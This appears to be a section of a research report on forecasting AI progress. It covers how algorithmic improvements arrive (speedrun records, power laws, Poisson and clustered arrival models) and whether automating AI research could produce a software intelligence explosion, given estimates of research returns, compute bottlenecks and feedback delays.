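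*The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark (2025)* lists the first ten records, from which we can calculate the size of the first nine improvements. Each of these raised training speed by 5 to 47 per cent, with an average of about 21 per cent. The remaining 67 improvements averaged less than 3 per cent. On a logarithmic scale, the first nine account for half of the total gain, and all 76 together are equivalent to at most about 21 improvements of equal size.

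The most original ideas did not produce the largest steps. METR classified each record by how novel its main idea was. Shallow and moderate ideas, such as changing settings or adopting a new software library, together made training about 21 times faster, and deeper ideas contributed the remaining factor of about 1.5 in the 31-fold speedup. METR counts the Muon optimizer as a breakthrough, and developers later used it in much larger models, but it raised training speed by only 26 per cent when it first appeared. The previous record, which adjusted the learning rate and added a known technique, had raised it by 43 per cent.

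The later improvements were also fairly cheap. In July, METR (2026) estimated that each further 1 per cent cost very roughly $2,500 in human labour.

The log shows the size of improvements better than how often the field makes them, because most of the early records applied already published techniques. *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress*, by one of the ablation study's authors, compares the speedup with progress since 2019 and gets a rate of only about 1.6-fold a year. It also finds no improvement in the log that clearly becomes more valuable at larger scales. The speedrun shows that ordinary improvements are small, but it provides little information about rare large ones, because a contest with a small model and fixed data would largely miss an invention like the Transformer.

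### How often a much larger improvement arrives

Erdil and Sevilla (2023), in *Power-Law Trends in Speedrunning and Machine Learning*, estimated how often large improvements occur. They first studied 1,731 world records in video-game speedrunning, where players try to finish a game in the shortest time. They then applied a similar model to record results on machine-learning benchmarks up to November 2021. In both cases, the typical size of the nth improvement follows a power law:

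typical size = c × n^β

where c is a constant for each game or benchmark. The exponent β was about −0.93 for the games and −0.57 for the benchmarks, on scales that suit each kind of record. The tenth improvement was therefore typically 12 per cent as large as the first in a game, and 27 per cent as large on a benchmark. Erdil and Sevilla took the slower decline as a sign that the benchmarks were still far from their limits.

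Individual improvements varied widely around this average. The model's 95 per cent range for the next one is from about a seventh of the typical size to seven times it. About one improvement in fifty should be ten times larger than recent ones. If the logarithms of the sizes follow a bell curve, as the model assumes, the largest tenth of improvements supply 39 per cent of the total gain, and fifty improvements are equivalent to only about 18 equal ones.

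These estimates come from short histories, since no benchmark in the data had more than 13 improvements. The model also leaves out sudden changes of pace. Some games switched from slow to fast progress, but Erdil and Sevilla had too few examples to model this. A lasting change of pace could matter more to a forecaster than one unusually large record.

Erdil and Sevilla also questioned the theory that records come from repeated random attempts. If players made attempts at a constant rate, each wait for a record should be about 2.7 times as long as the last, but the actual waits stayed roughly constant or grew slowly. Exponentially growing effort would explain this, as in Kortum's model, but Erdil and Sevilla objected that a modeller who can freely choose both the growth of effort and the distribution of ideas can fit any series of records, so a good fit is weak evidence for the theory.

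### What electronic components can show

Electronic components seem to improve in much sharper steps. M'Hamdi and Jeong found that 77.8 per cent of episodes of substantial advance lasted a single year. That share stayed between 72 and 83 per cent when they varied the definition of a substantial advance from a 12 per cent gain to a doubling. In the 73 three-year windows they examined that began with such an advance, the first gain supplied an average of 79.3 per cent of the total improvement.

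These percentages are less striking than they look. In the wider set of 204 measures that M'Hamdi and Jeong used for forecasting, a substantial advance occurred in 11 per cent of the observed years. If advances came independently at that rate, about 89 per cent of episodes would last one year, because rare events seldom fall in neighbouring years. A window chosen because it starts with a large gain will also usually have most of its improvement at the start. The data do count against smooth growth, because a component that improved by 30 per cent every year would have had one long episode.

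The component data show that a technology can improve in separate jumps over many years, but we can't infer from them how large the jumps in AI will be. M'Hamdi and Jeong chose the 29 measures by hand. They also tracked products on sale, so a jump might reflect the timing of a product launch rather than a discovery. Each measure covers one property of one kind of component, such as the clock speed of memory chips, so it is more like a single AI benchmark than an index of general capability, which averages over many abilities.

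### The case for continuity

Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* assumes "approximate continuity", meaning that general AI capabilities rise fairly smoothly and predictably with computation, data and research effort. Capabilities could still leap within months under this assumption if AI systems suddenly multiplied research effort, because progress is assumed to be smooth relative to these inputs rather than to time.

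The evidence for continuity is strongest for averages over many tasks. DeepMind cites work by Gadre and colleagues, who predicted a model's average error on 17 tasks to within one percentage point from models trained with a twentieth of the computation. Jumps on individual tasks are more common, but models rarely go from guessing to more than 90 per cent accuracy in one step. Some apparent jumps come from the scoring, since steady improvement in each part of an answer can look like a sudden gain if only a perfect answer gets credit.

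Some historical evidence also supports large jumps. DeepMind cites a study in which Grace and colleagues looked for sudden advances in other technologies and found several that each equalled more than a century of earlier progress. Grace nevertheless concluded that such a jump in AI was fairly unlikely.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), written by more than 100 independent experts, similarly finds that specific abilities can appear unpredictably even while overall performance improves steadily. For example, models became much better at adding large numbers once users prompted them to work step by step. The report also describes four scenarios for 2030 that it considers plausible, in which progress stalls, slows, continues or accelerates. A lack of major algorithmic breakthroughs could cause the stall, and significant breakthroughs contribute to the acceleration.

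The argument for continuity has an important gap, because most of the evidence concerns what happens when developers apply the same method with more computation, whereas arrival models are meant to predict when someone will find a better method. A Transformer and an LSTM can each improve smoothly with scale and still differ greatly in performance. DeepMind recognises that a radically different training technique could follow its own scaling law and produce a jump, but considers this unlikely. Gundlach and colleagues are more inclined to expect jumps, and suggest that future progress may depend on fundamentally new architectures, as they believe past progress did.

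### Reasoning models as a test

The arrival of reasoning models tests both views. Developers train these models to work through a problem in many steps before answering. OpenAI introduced the first, o1, in September 2024. Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* estimates that GPT-4o, o1's likely predecessor, would have needed about nine times as much pretraining computation to match o1 on a test of PhD-level science questions. Across several models and tests, the estimates range from 1 to 100 times, with a central value of about 10.

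At METR's starting pace of 13-fold annual growth in effective compute, a tenfold gain equals about 11 months of progress. Epoch AI thinks reasoning was plausibly a larger improvement than the Transformer on these tests, though the ablation study suggests the Transformer is worth much more at today's scale. About a tenth of the benchmarks Epoch AI examined showed essentially no improvement from reasoning, while most of the others rose by more than five percentage points.

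Whether this was a discontinuity depends on which inputs we count. The reasoning models probably took less than 20 per cent more computation to train than their ordinary counterparts, so the jump was large relative to training compute alone. But they also use far more computation to answer a question. Claude 3.7 Sonnet produces 10 to 20 times as many tokens when it reasons at length. For the Claude models, Epoch AI attributes roughly equal parts of the gain to reasoning training and to longer thinking. DeepMind's definition counts all computation, so reasoning models are a weaker counterexample than they first appear.

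Measurements of the best available models show progress speeding up, with no obvious sudden jump in capability. According to *Epoch AI's Frontier AI capabilities accelerated*, the Epoch Capabilities Index rose by about 8 points a year before April 2024 and by about 15 points a year afterwards. Growth in METR's time horizon sped up by 40 per cent in October 2024. The April date is five months before o1 appeared, so either the estimated date is imprecise or reasoning models were only part of the cause.

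Even without a visible step, the change was large enough to make a trend forecast badly wrong. A forecaster who extended the old line from April 2024 would have predicted 16 points of progress over two years, but the new pace gives 30, a difference of almost two years of progress at the old rate.

A Poisson model in which each improvement only raises the level of capability would miss changes in the growth rate. In that model, the standard deviation of total progress grows with the square root of time, so forecasting twice as far ahead multiplies it by about 1.4. If each improvement instead permanently raises the growth rate, the standard deviation grows in proportion to t^1.5, and forecasting twice as far ahead multiplies it by about 2.8. Such a model can produce a smooth curve for years and still give very uncertain forecasts for distant dates.

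### Why large gains can look smooth

This is partly because many groups work on different parts of the same problem. DeepMind argues that when people put great effort into improving something, their research divides into many streams, so a jump in one has a limited effect on the whole. If ten streams contribute equally to capability on a logarithmic scale, a tenfold gain in one raises overall capability by only 26 per cent.

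If the streams depend on one another, the weakest one can hold back the rest, so a breakthrough elsewhere may have little immediate effect. DeepMind sees this as a further reason to expect smooth progress. But dependence can also cause sudden jumps, because removing the last bottleneck may release the benefit of several earlier breakthroughs at once.

AI companies also spread out the effects of a discovery. Each model they release usually combines several improvements with more computation, and developers usually learn to use a new technique more effectively over the next few releases. If a tenfold gain takes four releases to appear, each release might improve on the last by 78 per cent. Other companies adopt the technique and release their own models in between, which divides the progress of the best available model into even smaller steps.

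Many small improvements can also look like one large one when they are released together. The NanoGPT contest has a second track for a larger model, and *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress* reports that most of that track's speedup came in essentially one step, when contributors transferred the innovations accumulated on the smaller model's track. Someone who saw only the second track might have mistaken dozens of small improvements for a breakthrough.

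The number of visible steps is therefore a poor guide to the number of independent discoveries, which is what matters for a forecast. Suppose a capability curve shows twelve equal gains, but they came from three independent breakthroughs that produced four gains each. A forecaster who treats all twelve gains as independent will calculate a relative standard deviation of 29 per cent for the time the next equally large rise in capability will take. The correct figure, based on three breakthroughs, is 58 per cent.

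## Whether improvements arrive independently of one another

The Erlang formula and the compound Poisson process both assume that improvements arrive independently. If they don't, a forecaster can get the average date right and still badly misjudge the range of dates around it. We can test this assumption against history. If improvements arrive independently at a constant rate, the waits between them should be exponentially distributed, so only about one in 22,000 should last more than ten times the average. The time since the last improvement should have no correlation with the time to the next, and the number of improvements in periods of equal length should have a variance equal to its mean.

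### Records in nine fields

In *Universal Dynamics of Punctuated Progress*, Yin and Wang looked for these patterns in 6.8 million solutions to about 6,700 tasks. The tasks come from nine fields: superconductors, protein structures, AI, computational biomedicine, two data-science contest platforms, programming contests, Formula 1 racing and a laboratory experiment in which chains of volunteers improved a wheel. The AI data cover 10,439 algorithms on 385 benchmark tasks. Yin and Wang put the attempts at each task in order and marked those that set a record.

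The waits between records were far from exponentially distributed in all nine fields. Their distribution had a heavy tail, close to a power law with an exponent between 2 and 3. At an exponent of 2.5, waits longer than ten times the average are about 32 times rarer than waits longer than the average, compared with 8,100 times rarer under an exponential distribution. Most attempts therefore fell within a few long waits.

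The number of records grew more slowly than the number of attempts, so the chance that an attempt would set a record was not constant. But records grew faster than the logarithmic rate that record theory predicts for independent draws from a fixed distribution.

The longer a task had gone without a record, the longer its next record was likely to take. In a Poisson process, the number of records becomes more predictable relative to its size as the history gets longer. Here it hardly did, because the variance grew roughly with the square of the mean.

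### Radical resets and incremental refinements

Yin and Wang explain these patterns using a model with two kinds of attempt. A solution consists of many components, and its performance is a weighted sum of their scores. A radical attempt replaces every component with a new random version. An incremental attempt starts from the best solution so far and replaces only one component. If the replacement is better, the search moves to the next component; otherwise, it retries the same one.

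Most records come from incremental attempts. Suppose the search has just moved to a new component. After w attempts there are w new versions plus the existing one, and each is equally likely to be the best, so

P(no improvement in w attempts) = 1 / (w + 1)

Half of the components improve at the first attempt, but one in a hundred has still not improved after 99. If we cut off waits longer than the total number of attempts n, the average wait is about ln n. The expected number of records in n attempts then grows in proportion to

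n / ln n

The share of radical attempts affects the number of records but not how that number grows with more attempts, as long as some attempts are incremental. Going from a thousand attempts to a million multiplies the number of records by 500. It would grow by a factor of 1,000 if every attempt had the same chance of setting a record, and would not quite double if attempts were independent draws.

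The model also produces the correlation between waits. If many attempts have failed to improve a component, its current version is probably very good already, so many more attempts will probably fail. After Q failed attempts, the chance that the next w also fail is about Q/(Q + w). This is the formula for a single breakthrough whose rate is unknown, with attempts in place of years.

In this model, the number of records doesn't become much more predictable over a long history, because a few very long waits can take up a large share of all attempts. Its relative standard deviation falls by only 29 per cent between a thousand attempts and a million, compared with 96 per cent for a Poisson process with the same growth in its mean.

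### Clustering or differences between tasks

Tasks that differ in difficulty would produce both correlated waits and a high variance, so these patterns don't prove that one record helps to bring about the next. Suppose each attempt has a 1 in 10 chance of setting a record on half of all tasks and a 1 in 100 chance on the other half, with every attempt independent. A task that has just had a long wait for a record is probably one of the hard ones, so its next wait will probably be long too. The variance in the number of records across tasks is about 5 times the mean after 100 attempts and 38 times the mean after 1,000. It eventually grows with the square of the mean, as it does in the real data.

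A rule change in a series of programming contests provides better evidence that records cause other records. In the earlier contests, participants could always see the best solution so far, but the organisers later hid solutions for the first two days. Yin and Wang found that open phases produced about 2.3 times as many records as hidden phases of the same length. Records also came faster within a single contest once the solutions became visible, an increase that differences between contests can't explain.

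In closed data-science competitions, current record holders kept setting records at a nearly constant rate per attempt, while everyone else's rate fell roughly in proportion to 1/n. This is weaker evidence because record holders may simply be more skilled. But both results fit the idea that access to the best existing solution makes the next improvement easier to find. AI developers give others that access when they publish their methods or release their models.

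AI as a whole has only one history to observe. A forecaster who doesn't know whether the remaining problems are easy or hard faces the same uncertainty as someone who draws a task at random from the study. Even if the records within each task were independent, they would not be independent to the forecaster, because each arrival would change the forecaster's estimate of the rate.

### From attempts to years

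The study measures waits in attempts, but a forecaster needs them in years. The conversion depends on how fast research effort grows and can reverse the apparent conclusion. If the total number of attempts starts at 1,000 and quadruples every year, independent draws give the steady 1.39 records a year calculated earlier. If the total number of records instead grows as n/ln n, where n is the number of attempts, each year brings about 3.5 times as many new records as the year before.

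Records per year can rise rapidly even if the number of records grows more slowly than the number of attempts, as long as attempts increase fast enough. If n attempts produce exactly n/ln n records, a new record takes about 8 attempts after the first thousand and about 15 after the first million. Attempts per year would therefore have to grow very slowly for the yearly rate of records to stay constant. However, more records don't necessarily mean faster progress, because later records on machine-learning benchmarks are typically smaller improvements.

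Converting attempts to years also changes the distribution of waiting times between records. With independent draws, the chance that the next w attempts after the first n bring no record is n/(n + w), which has a heavy tail. But if the number of attempts per year grows exponentially, then by Yang's result the waits in years are close to exponentially distributed. A heavy tail in waits measured in attempts therefore doesn't rule out records following a Poisson process when time is measured in years.

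Over shorter periods, growth in effort makes little difference, so any clustering in attempts also appears in calendar time. If refinements in AI research work as they do in the model, we should expect some bursts of improvements over weeks or months, even if the yearly counts look close to Poisson.

Benchmark records are also a poor measure of research improvements. One new training method can set records on dozens of benchmarks at once, while a method that halves the cost of training may set none. Some records come from larger models rather than better ideas. Researchers may leave failed attempts unpublished, which makes success look more frequent than it is.

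The AI data are also limited, with an average of 27 attempts per task. That is too few to show a wait of hundreds of attempts or to distinguish well between formulas for long-run growth. The case for applying n/ln n to AI research therefore rests mostly on its success in other fields. In the study, 85 per cent of the solutions come from the data-science platform Kaggle.

### What counts as one improvement

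Any test of independence also depends on how a historian counts improvements. Suppose improvements follow a Poisson process and arrive every four months on average, but the historian records only every third one as a "breakthrough". Breakthroughs then arrive once a year on average, but more regularly than in a Poisson process, because the long-run variance in their number is a third of the mean instead of equal to it.

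The process also stops being memoryless. Just after one breakthrough, the chance of another within a month is 0.2 per cent, because three improvements would have to arrive in that time. After a year without a breakthrough, the chance is 13 per cent. In a Poisson process with one breakthrough a year, it would always be 8 per cent. The nine fields showed the opposite pattern, in which a long wait meant that the next record was probably further away.

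Batch releases make discoveries look clustered. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) describes an extreme case, in which OpenAI published AI-written manuscripts on 372 problems on 6 October 2026. If a historian's log for the year had these 372 problems in October and none in the other months, the monthly mean would be 31 and the variance 11,532, or 372 times the mean. That ratio equals the size of the batch, and would be the same if the model had found the proofs at regular intervals.

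The dates on the manuscripts don't reliably show when the results were discovered. Retraction Watch links to a manuscript with 18 September in its file name. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) links to one dated 7 October, a day after the release, so at least some of the dates must mark revisions rather than discoveries. OpenAI had also published a batch of results before, in *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*.

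Even if we knew exactly when each discovery was made, the discoveries would not be independent, because hundreds of the solutions came from applying one capable model to many problems with modest computation. Leech and colleagues report that OpenAI posed about 4,000 open problems to the model, and OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* reports that the average computation per result was equivalent to roughly three hours of ChatGPT Pro use.

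Some of the results also depend on each other. The proof about Hilbert's tenth problem for rational numbers, which asks whether an algorithm can decide if an equation has a solution in fractions, uses two other new results from the same release. Four other papers cite the release's new theorem on the zeros of the Riemann zeta function. Mistakes can spread the same way. Only one of the three manuscripts OpenAI withdrew contained the sign error, but the other two relied on that manuscript.

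A historian could count manuscripts, problems or the ideas inside the proofs. In *What the Machine Invented*, Xie (2026) counted ideas for 38 of the 372 problem families, usually identifying up to three candidate new devices in each. Many of the proofs applied established methods in new settings, so a solved problem need not contain a new method. Xie also took a lemma from one family, which OpenAI's model had applied to circuits of depth three, and used it to derive a result for circuits of every fixed depth. In this case one discovery led directly to another, whereas in a Poisson process one arrival does not affect the chance of the next.

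It may be most sensible for a forecast of AI capability to count all the proofs as one improvement. They are improvements in mathematics, but they are all evidence of the same improvement in AI, which is the model that produced them. Li and colleagues similarly note that the release's total is a count of manuscripts, not of independent breakthroughs.

There is no correct unit for counting improvements, but a forecaster can avoid some mistakes by dating each improvement from its discovery where possible, and by using the same definition for the arrival rate and the number still needed. The expected date then hardly depends on the definition, because splitting every improvement in two doubles both the rate and the number needed. The range of dates still depends on which improvements share a cause.

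### How dependence widens the range of dates

Two standard models add dependence to a Poisson process. In a Cox process, the arrival rate is itself random. Improvements are independent of one another once we know the rate, but they all depend on it, as AI projects all depend on the same supply of chips and money. In a self-exciting process, each arrival temporarily raises the chance of another, as an earthquake raises the chance of aftershocks. This describes a breakthrough that other groups quickly copy and refine.

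The earlier example had nine improvements with an average of four months between them. In a Cox process version, the average wait is either two months or six, with equal probability, and stays the same throughout. In a self-exciting version, each improvement has an even chance of leading to a quick follow-up, which takes one month on average, and otherwise the next improvement takes seven months on average. The expected crossing time is three years in every case.

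| How improvements arrive | Standard deviation | 5th to 95th percentile | Chance of crossing within 1 year | Chance of still waiting after 6 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independently, at a known rate | 1.0 years | 1.6 to 4.8 years | 0.4% | 0.7% |
| With quick follow-ups (self-exciting) | 1.5 years | 1.1 to 5.7 years | 4% | 4% |
| At a shared random rate (Cox) | 1.9 years | 0.9 to 6.5 years | 8% | 8% |

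Dependence between improvements makes both very early and very late dates more likely. A forecaster who assumed independence would underestimate the chance of crossing the threshold within a year by a factor of 10 in the self-exciting case and 20 in the Cox case.

A quiet period also changes the expected wait by different amounts under the two kinds of dependence. Suppose the first six months bring no improvement. With independent arrivals at a known rate, the expected remaining wait is still three years. In the self-exciting case it rises only to 3.2 years, because the field has missed one quick follow-up but later improvements can still be followed quickly by others. In the Cox case it rises to 4.1 years, because six months without an improvement makes the slow rate much more likely, and that rate would apply to all nine improvements.

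A shared unknown matters even more in a model with feedback, where the returns to research effort, r, affect every wait. Li and colleagues calculated the smooth equation's explosion time for a range of values of r, chosen to match a published 90 per cent interval of 0.73 to 2.09. Where r was above 1, the median time was 17 months, but 15 per cent of cases took more than five years and 7 per cent took more than ten. When r was known and each improvement doubled capability, the 95th percentile was only 32 months.

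If r can be arbitrarily close to 1, the chance of still waiting for an explosion after t months provably falls, eventually, only in proportion to 1/t. The average wait is then infinite, even if we count only the cases in which an explosion is certain. Dividing progress into many small improvements doesn't shorten this tail, because every improvement depends on the same r.

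## Whether AI research done by AI raises the arrival rate

The feedback model depends on the value of r, the returns to research effort, when AI research is fully automated. Nobody can measure that value yet, because people still direct the research. Forecasters instead use signs that AI is already speeding up research, and estimates of r from years when people did almost all of it.

### How much AI has sped up research so far

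Public benchmarks can't show how much AI contributes to its own development, as Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* points out, so the best evidence comes from inside the companies. The most detailed outside study is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR spent 11 weeks studying internal test results, computing and staffing data, and employee surveys, and interviewed about 15 employees. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before.

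The estimated speedup ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times, depending on how the team analysed the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 times if they include other companies' models. The team is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the acceleration, and tentatively attributes about 80 per cent of the current acceleration to AI assistance. If the pace has doubled, AI assistance would account for a speedup of roughly 1.7 to 1.8 times.

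Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, gives the comparison period as March 2024 to October 2025. Epoch AI's index had already sped up by then, so a speedup relative to that period would be a second acceleration. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) argues that Anthropic has probably crossed a threshold in its own safety policy, which requires that progress be twice as fast as the best sustained rate before AI contributed much, and that AI be a plausible cause.

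Outsiders can't check most of this. METR disclosed that Anthropic redacted more than half of the evidence its researchers found most informative, and that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. METR accepts no payment for its work, although AI companies give it access to their models (Chan and Huamani, 2026, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*).

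The companies' own figures show a much larger change in activity. Chan and colleagues report that the share of Anthropic's research and development that AI completed with only high-level supervision rose from 1 to 26 per cent between March and August 2026. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, the company's engineers ship eight times as much code per quarter as in 2024. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that by mid-August the median researcher used more than $600 of AI computation a day at customer prices. Among researchers who ran experiments, the average number per person was the highest since records began in January 2025.

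None of these figures measures research progress. OpenAI warns that its available compute also grew, and that the tasks hardest to automate will take up more of its researchers' time and become the bottleneck. High-level planning made up a minimal share of what its agents wrote, and people had to step in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. Li and colleagues likewise note that, in the feedback equation, agent running time measures neither the effective amount of research labour nor r. Anthropic had eight times the code but perhaps twice the pace, which suggests that activity and progress are only loosely connected.

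### Why a faster pace may not last

The pace of AI progress could double because improvements arrive twice as often or because they are twice as large. Even an increase in the arrival rate may be temporary, so a doubled pace doesn't prove that a feedback loop has started.

In the earlier record-theory example, fourfold yearly growth in attempts gave 1.39 improvements a year. Suppose automation multiplies the number of attempts per year by five overnight, and that number then keeps quadrupling every year. The arrival rate jumps to 6.9 a year, because there are now five times as many chances to beat the same record. But the new attempts soon raise the record, so the rate falls to 1.7 after one year and 1.5 after two.

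The arrival rate keeps rising only if research effort grows at an ever faster percentage rate, which under full automation requires r to be above 1.

### How researchers estimate r

Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, estimated r from the history of computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models. Roughly, r is the number of times software efficiency doubles for each doubling of research effort. If effort doubles every two years and efficiency doubles every year, r is 2.

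They measured research effort by the number of papers published in each field. They had only an average growth rate for efficiency, so they assumed the rate had been constant. They then used Bayesian inference, starting from deliberately vague assumptions, to find the values of λ (the returns to research labour) and β (how quickly ideas get harder to find) that would produce that growth from that effort. Chan and colleagues cite the resulting central estimates of r, which lie between 1.2 and 1.9. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) had also concluded that feedback could overcome diminishing returns.

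Weaknesses in the data could bias estimates of r in either direction. Counting only papers on language models leaves out ideas borrowed from other fields, such as the residual connections that the Transformer took from computer vision. If effort in those fields grew more slowly, the true r would be higher than the estimate. The estimates also leave out most improvements that developers make after the main training run, which again makes r look too low.

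Growth in computing power biases the estimates the other way. As Chan and colleagues explain, software and compute improved together in the years the data cover, and some software gains, such as those from the Transformer, exist only at large scale. An estimate that credits all of the software gains to research effort will be too high for a period when compute grows slowly.

The equation itself may also fail, because economists developed it for economies in which research effort grows by a few per cent a year, whereas automation could multiply effort by thousands. Ho and Whitfill point out that, under the equation, infinitely many researchers would make infinite progress in five minutes, even though experiments take time to run.

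### Whether compute for experiments holds research back

The best calculation on the sceptical side also comes from Ho and Whitfill. Researchers need computing power to test ideas, and automation does not supply more of it. They considered a standard formula (Cobb–Douglas) in which research output depends on both inputs:

research output = compute^s × labour^(1−s)

Here s is the share of the research budget spent on compute. OpenAI's 2024 budget included about $1 billion for research compute and $700 million for salaries, which makes s 59 per cent, and a broader calculation gives 75 per cent. Ho and Whitfill settled on two-thirds. If compute stays fixed while AI multiplies labour, only the labour term grows, so r falls to a third of its estimated value. Central estimates of r then drop from between 1.2 and 1.9 to between 0.4 and 0.6, and progress slows instead of accelerating.

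Their second method avoids counting papers. It divides growth in software efficiency at the frontier by growth in OpenAI's research inputs, with compute and staff weighted by their shares of spending:

r = 1.1 / (0.67 × 1.3 + 0.33 × 0.85) = 0.96

The figures are continuous yearly growth rates, so 1.1 means about a threefold increase each year. This estimate is already slightly below 1, and adjusting for fixed compute lowers it to 0.3.

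The table shows how much the chance that r is above 1 depends on the adjustment. Li and colleagues fitted a log-normal distribution to the first interval, which gives a chance of 74 per cent. The other figures come from applying the same method to the other two fields, and then to r divided by three.

| Field | 90 per cent interval for r | Chance that r is above 1 | The same, if fixed compute cuts r to a third |
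|---|---|---|---|
| Computer vision | 0.73 to 2.09 | 74% | 0.3% |
| Reinforcement learning | 0.38 to 2.71 | 51% | 3% |
| Language models | 1.07 to 3.21 | 97% | 7% |

The log-normal curve fits the middle row worse than the others, so 51 per cent is probably somewhat low. Even so, the disagreement between fields matters less than the disagreement about compute.

A guess about productivity inside Anthropic fits the lower values of λ. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* estimates that AI progress would be twice as fast if every employee worked about five times as fast. With λ at 1.40 and no compute constraint, five times the labour would make progress 9.5 times as fast. If the compute constraint cuts λ to a third of that, progress would be 2.1 times as fast. Anthropic was more pessimistic and thought a doubling would need about ten times the productivity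 gain it had observed.

However, the formula with fixed shares is only one possibility, and there is little evidence for any particular formula. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, used data from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek for 2014 to 2024 to estimate how easily labour can replace compute. They got conflicting results from two versions of their model. In one, labour and compute are substitutes, so a large automated workforce could make up for a shortage of chips. In the other, which assumes that useful experiments must grow along with the largest training runs, they are strong complements, so extra labour soon achieves very little.

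Which version is right depends on how well small experiments predict what will work at large scale. Chan and colleagues note that developers can already extrapolate from very small models in some cases, and that automated research might improve this extrapolation. But an idea that helps only the largest models will look useless in a small experiment.

A compute limit could still allow a short burst of very fast progress. *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* describes a formula under which even an unlimited supply of superintelligent researchers would speed up software progress only about 30-fold. Suppose automation delivered that full speedup at once, and ideas then got harder to find at the rate in Chan and colleagues' example. Progress would slow to its original pace after nearly five doublings of software quality, but those doublings would take about six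 months, compared with 22 months at the original pace. This case matters for forecasts of a threshold a few doublings away, even if r is well below 1.

### Tasks that AI can't do

Automation may also leave some tasks to people. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli assumes that AI can do a growing share of research tasks but never all of them, and that human researchers move to the remaining tasks. In this model, "capability" is the share of tasks AI can do, and "efficiency" is how much work it does on those tasks with a given amount of computing power.

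Suppose AI can do a share α of the tasks. Even with unlimited AI labour, research output can't exceed its human-only level by more than a factor of

(1 / (1 − α))^(1/(1−σ))

where σ measures how easily more work on one task makes up for less work on another. At the paper's value of 0.61, the limit is a factor of about 6 when AI can do half the tasks and about 370 when it can do nine-tenths. Better efficiency brings research closer to the limit, but only better capability can raise it. Capability isn't enough alone either, because the same chips have to cover more tasks, which leaves less computation for each.

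An explosion requires returns above 1 for both capability and efficiency, so the lower of the two determines whether one occurs. Tadepalli estimates returns of 3.45 for capability (95 per cent interval 0.60 to 8.22) and 1.07 for efficiency (0.45 to 2.52). An explosion occurs in 49 per cent of the simulations.

The capability estimate is based partly on METR's time horizons, so doubts about benchmarks apply to it too. Naam argues that horizons on real internal work are far shorter and that the gap is growing. But capability progress would have to be more than 70 per cent slower than Tadepalli assumes for the central estimate to fall below 1, so this objection would have to be very strong to change the result.

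Efficiency has almost no such margin, and it gives the lower return in 80 per cent of the simulations. An explosion occurs in none of the fifth of simulations with the slowest efficiency progress, and in 85 per cent of the fifth with the fastest. Existing estimates of the rate of efficiency progress differ by a factor of ten. Tadepalli calculates that learning the true rate would remove 45 per cent of the uncertainty about whether an explosion occurs, more than learning all the other inputs together.

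The 49 per cent figure is probably too high as an overall probability, because the model counts only the computing power used to run AI researchers. It leaves out the computing power they need for experiments and for training new models, which is the subject of the strongest sceptical arguments.

Some tasks may stay hard because AI lacks the right data. Chan and colleagues expect the supply of internet text to grow too slowly to support even today's pace after 2028. Developers can replace some of this text by letting models attempt problems and learn from the results, which works well in mathematics and coding because a computer can check the answers. Much of AI research also gives quick feedback, but biology often requires slow physical experiments. Interconnects' *State of play of AI progress* is more sceptical overall, and predicts that AI will become reliable at many tasks without transforming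 the fields those tasks belong to.

### The time one round takes

The feedback equation assumes that every improvement starts to help with research immediately. In practice, developers first have to test each one, train a model that uses it and deploy that model. Ord calls the time for one round of this loop the generation time, and argues that most models of AI progress understate its importance.

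However large each improvement is, capability can reach infinity at a finite date only if the generation time shrinks towards zero fast enough for infinitely many rounds to fit in before that date. If every round takes three months, only eight fit into two years. Even if each round squared the system's capability, so that 10 became 100 and then 10,000, the result after eight rounds would be a 1 followed by 256 zeros, which is still finite. But if the first round takes a year, the next six months, the next three months, and so on, infinitely many rounds take two years in total. Even if each adds only a fixed amount, capability grows past every finite level before the two years are up.

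This seems unlikely for real AI development. According to Chan and colleagues, the largest training runs can take three months or more. Developers can shorten the loop by repeatedly improving an existing model instead of training a new one, and more efficient training lets them reach a given level sooner. How far either method can go is unclear. Ord expects any period of faster-than-exponential progress to end once developers can't shorten the loop any further.

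### A fixed delay still allows early dates

Li and colleagues prove a matching result for the feedback equation. They assume that an improvement takes a fixed time D to reach the automated workforce, while the difficulty of finding new ideas depends on the latest software:

dA/dt = c × A(t)^(1−β) × (k × A(t − D))^λ

Progress made before any period of length D determines how good the AI researchers are during that period, so they can make only a finite amount of progress in it. The same holds for each later period, so software quality never becomes infinite, whatever the value of r. Li and colleagues prove the same result for a version with random arrivals.

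If r is above 1, growth is still faster than exponential. The logarithm of software quality is eventually multiplied by r over each period of length D. With a three-month delay and r = 1.386, the logarithm doubles about every 6.4 months. A system 100 times better than at the start would be 10,000 times better after one doubling and 100 million times better after two.

Growth approaches that pace only in the long run. The table gives the solution for the earlier example, where software quality initially grows at a rate of one doubling every 4.5 months, assuming that the AI systems doing research at the start are the best then available. All the columns treat progress as smooth, so the dates with feedback are a little earlier than the average dates would be if each improvement doubled capability at once.

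| Doublings to the threshold | Steady growth | Feedback, no delay | Feedback, three-month delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 13.5 months | 9 months | 15 months |
| 9 | 40.5 months | 15 months | 31 months |
| 20 | 90 months | 17 months | 43 months |
| No limit | never | 17 months | never |

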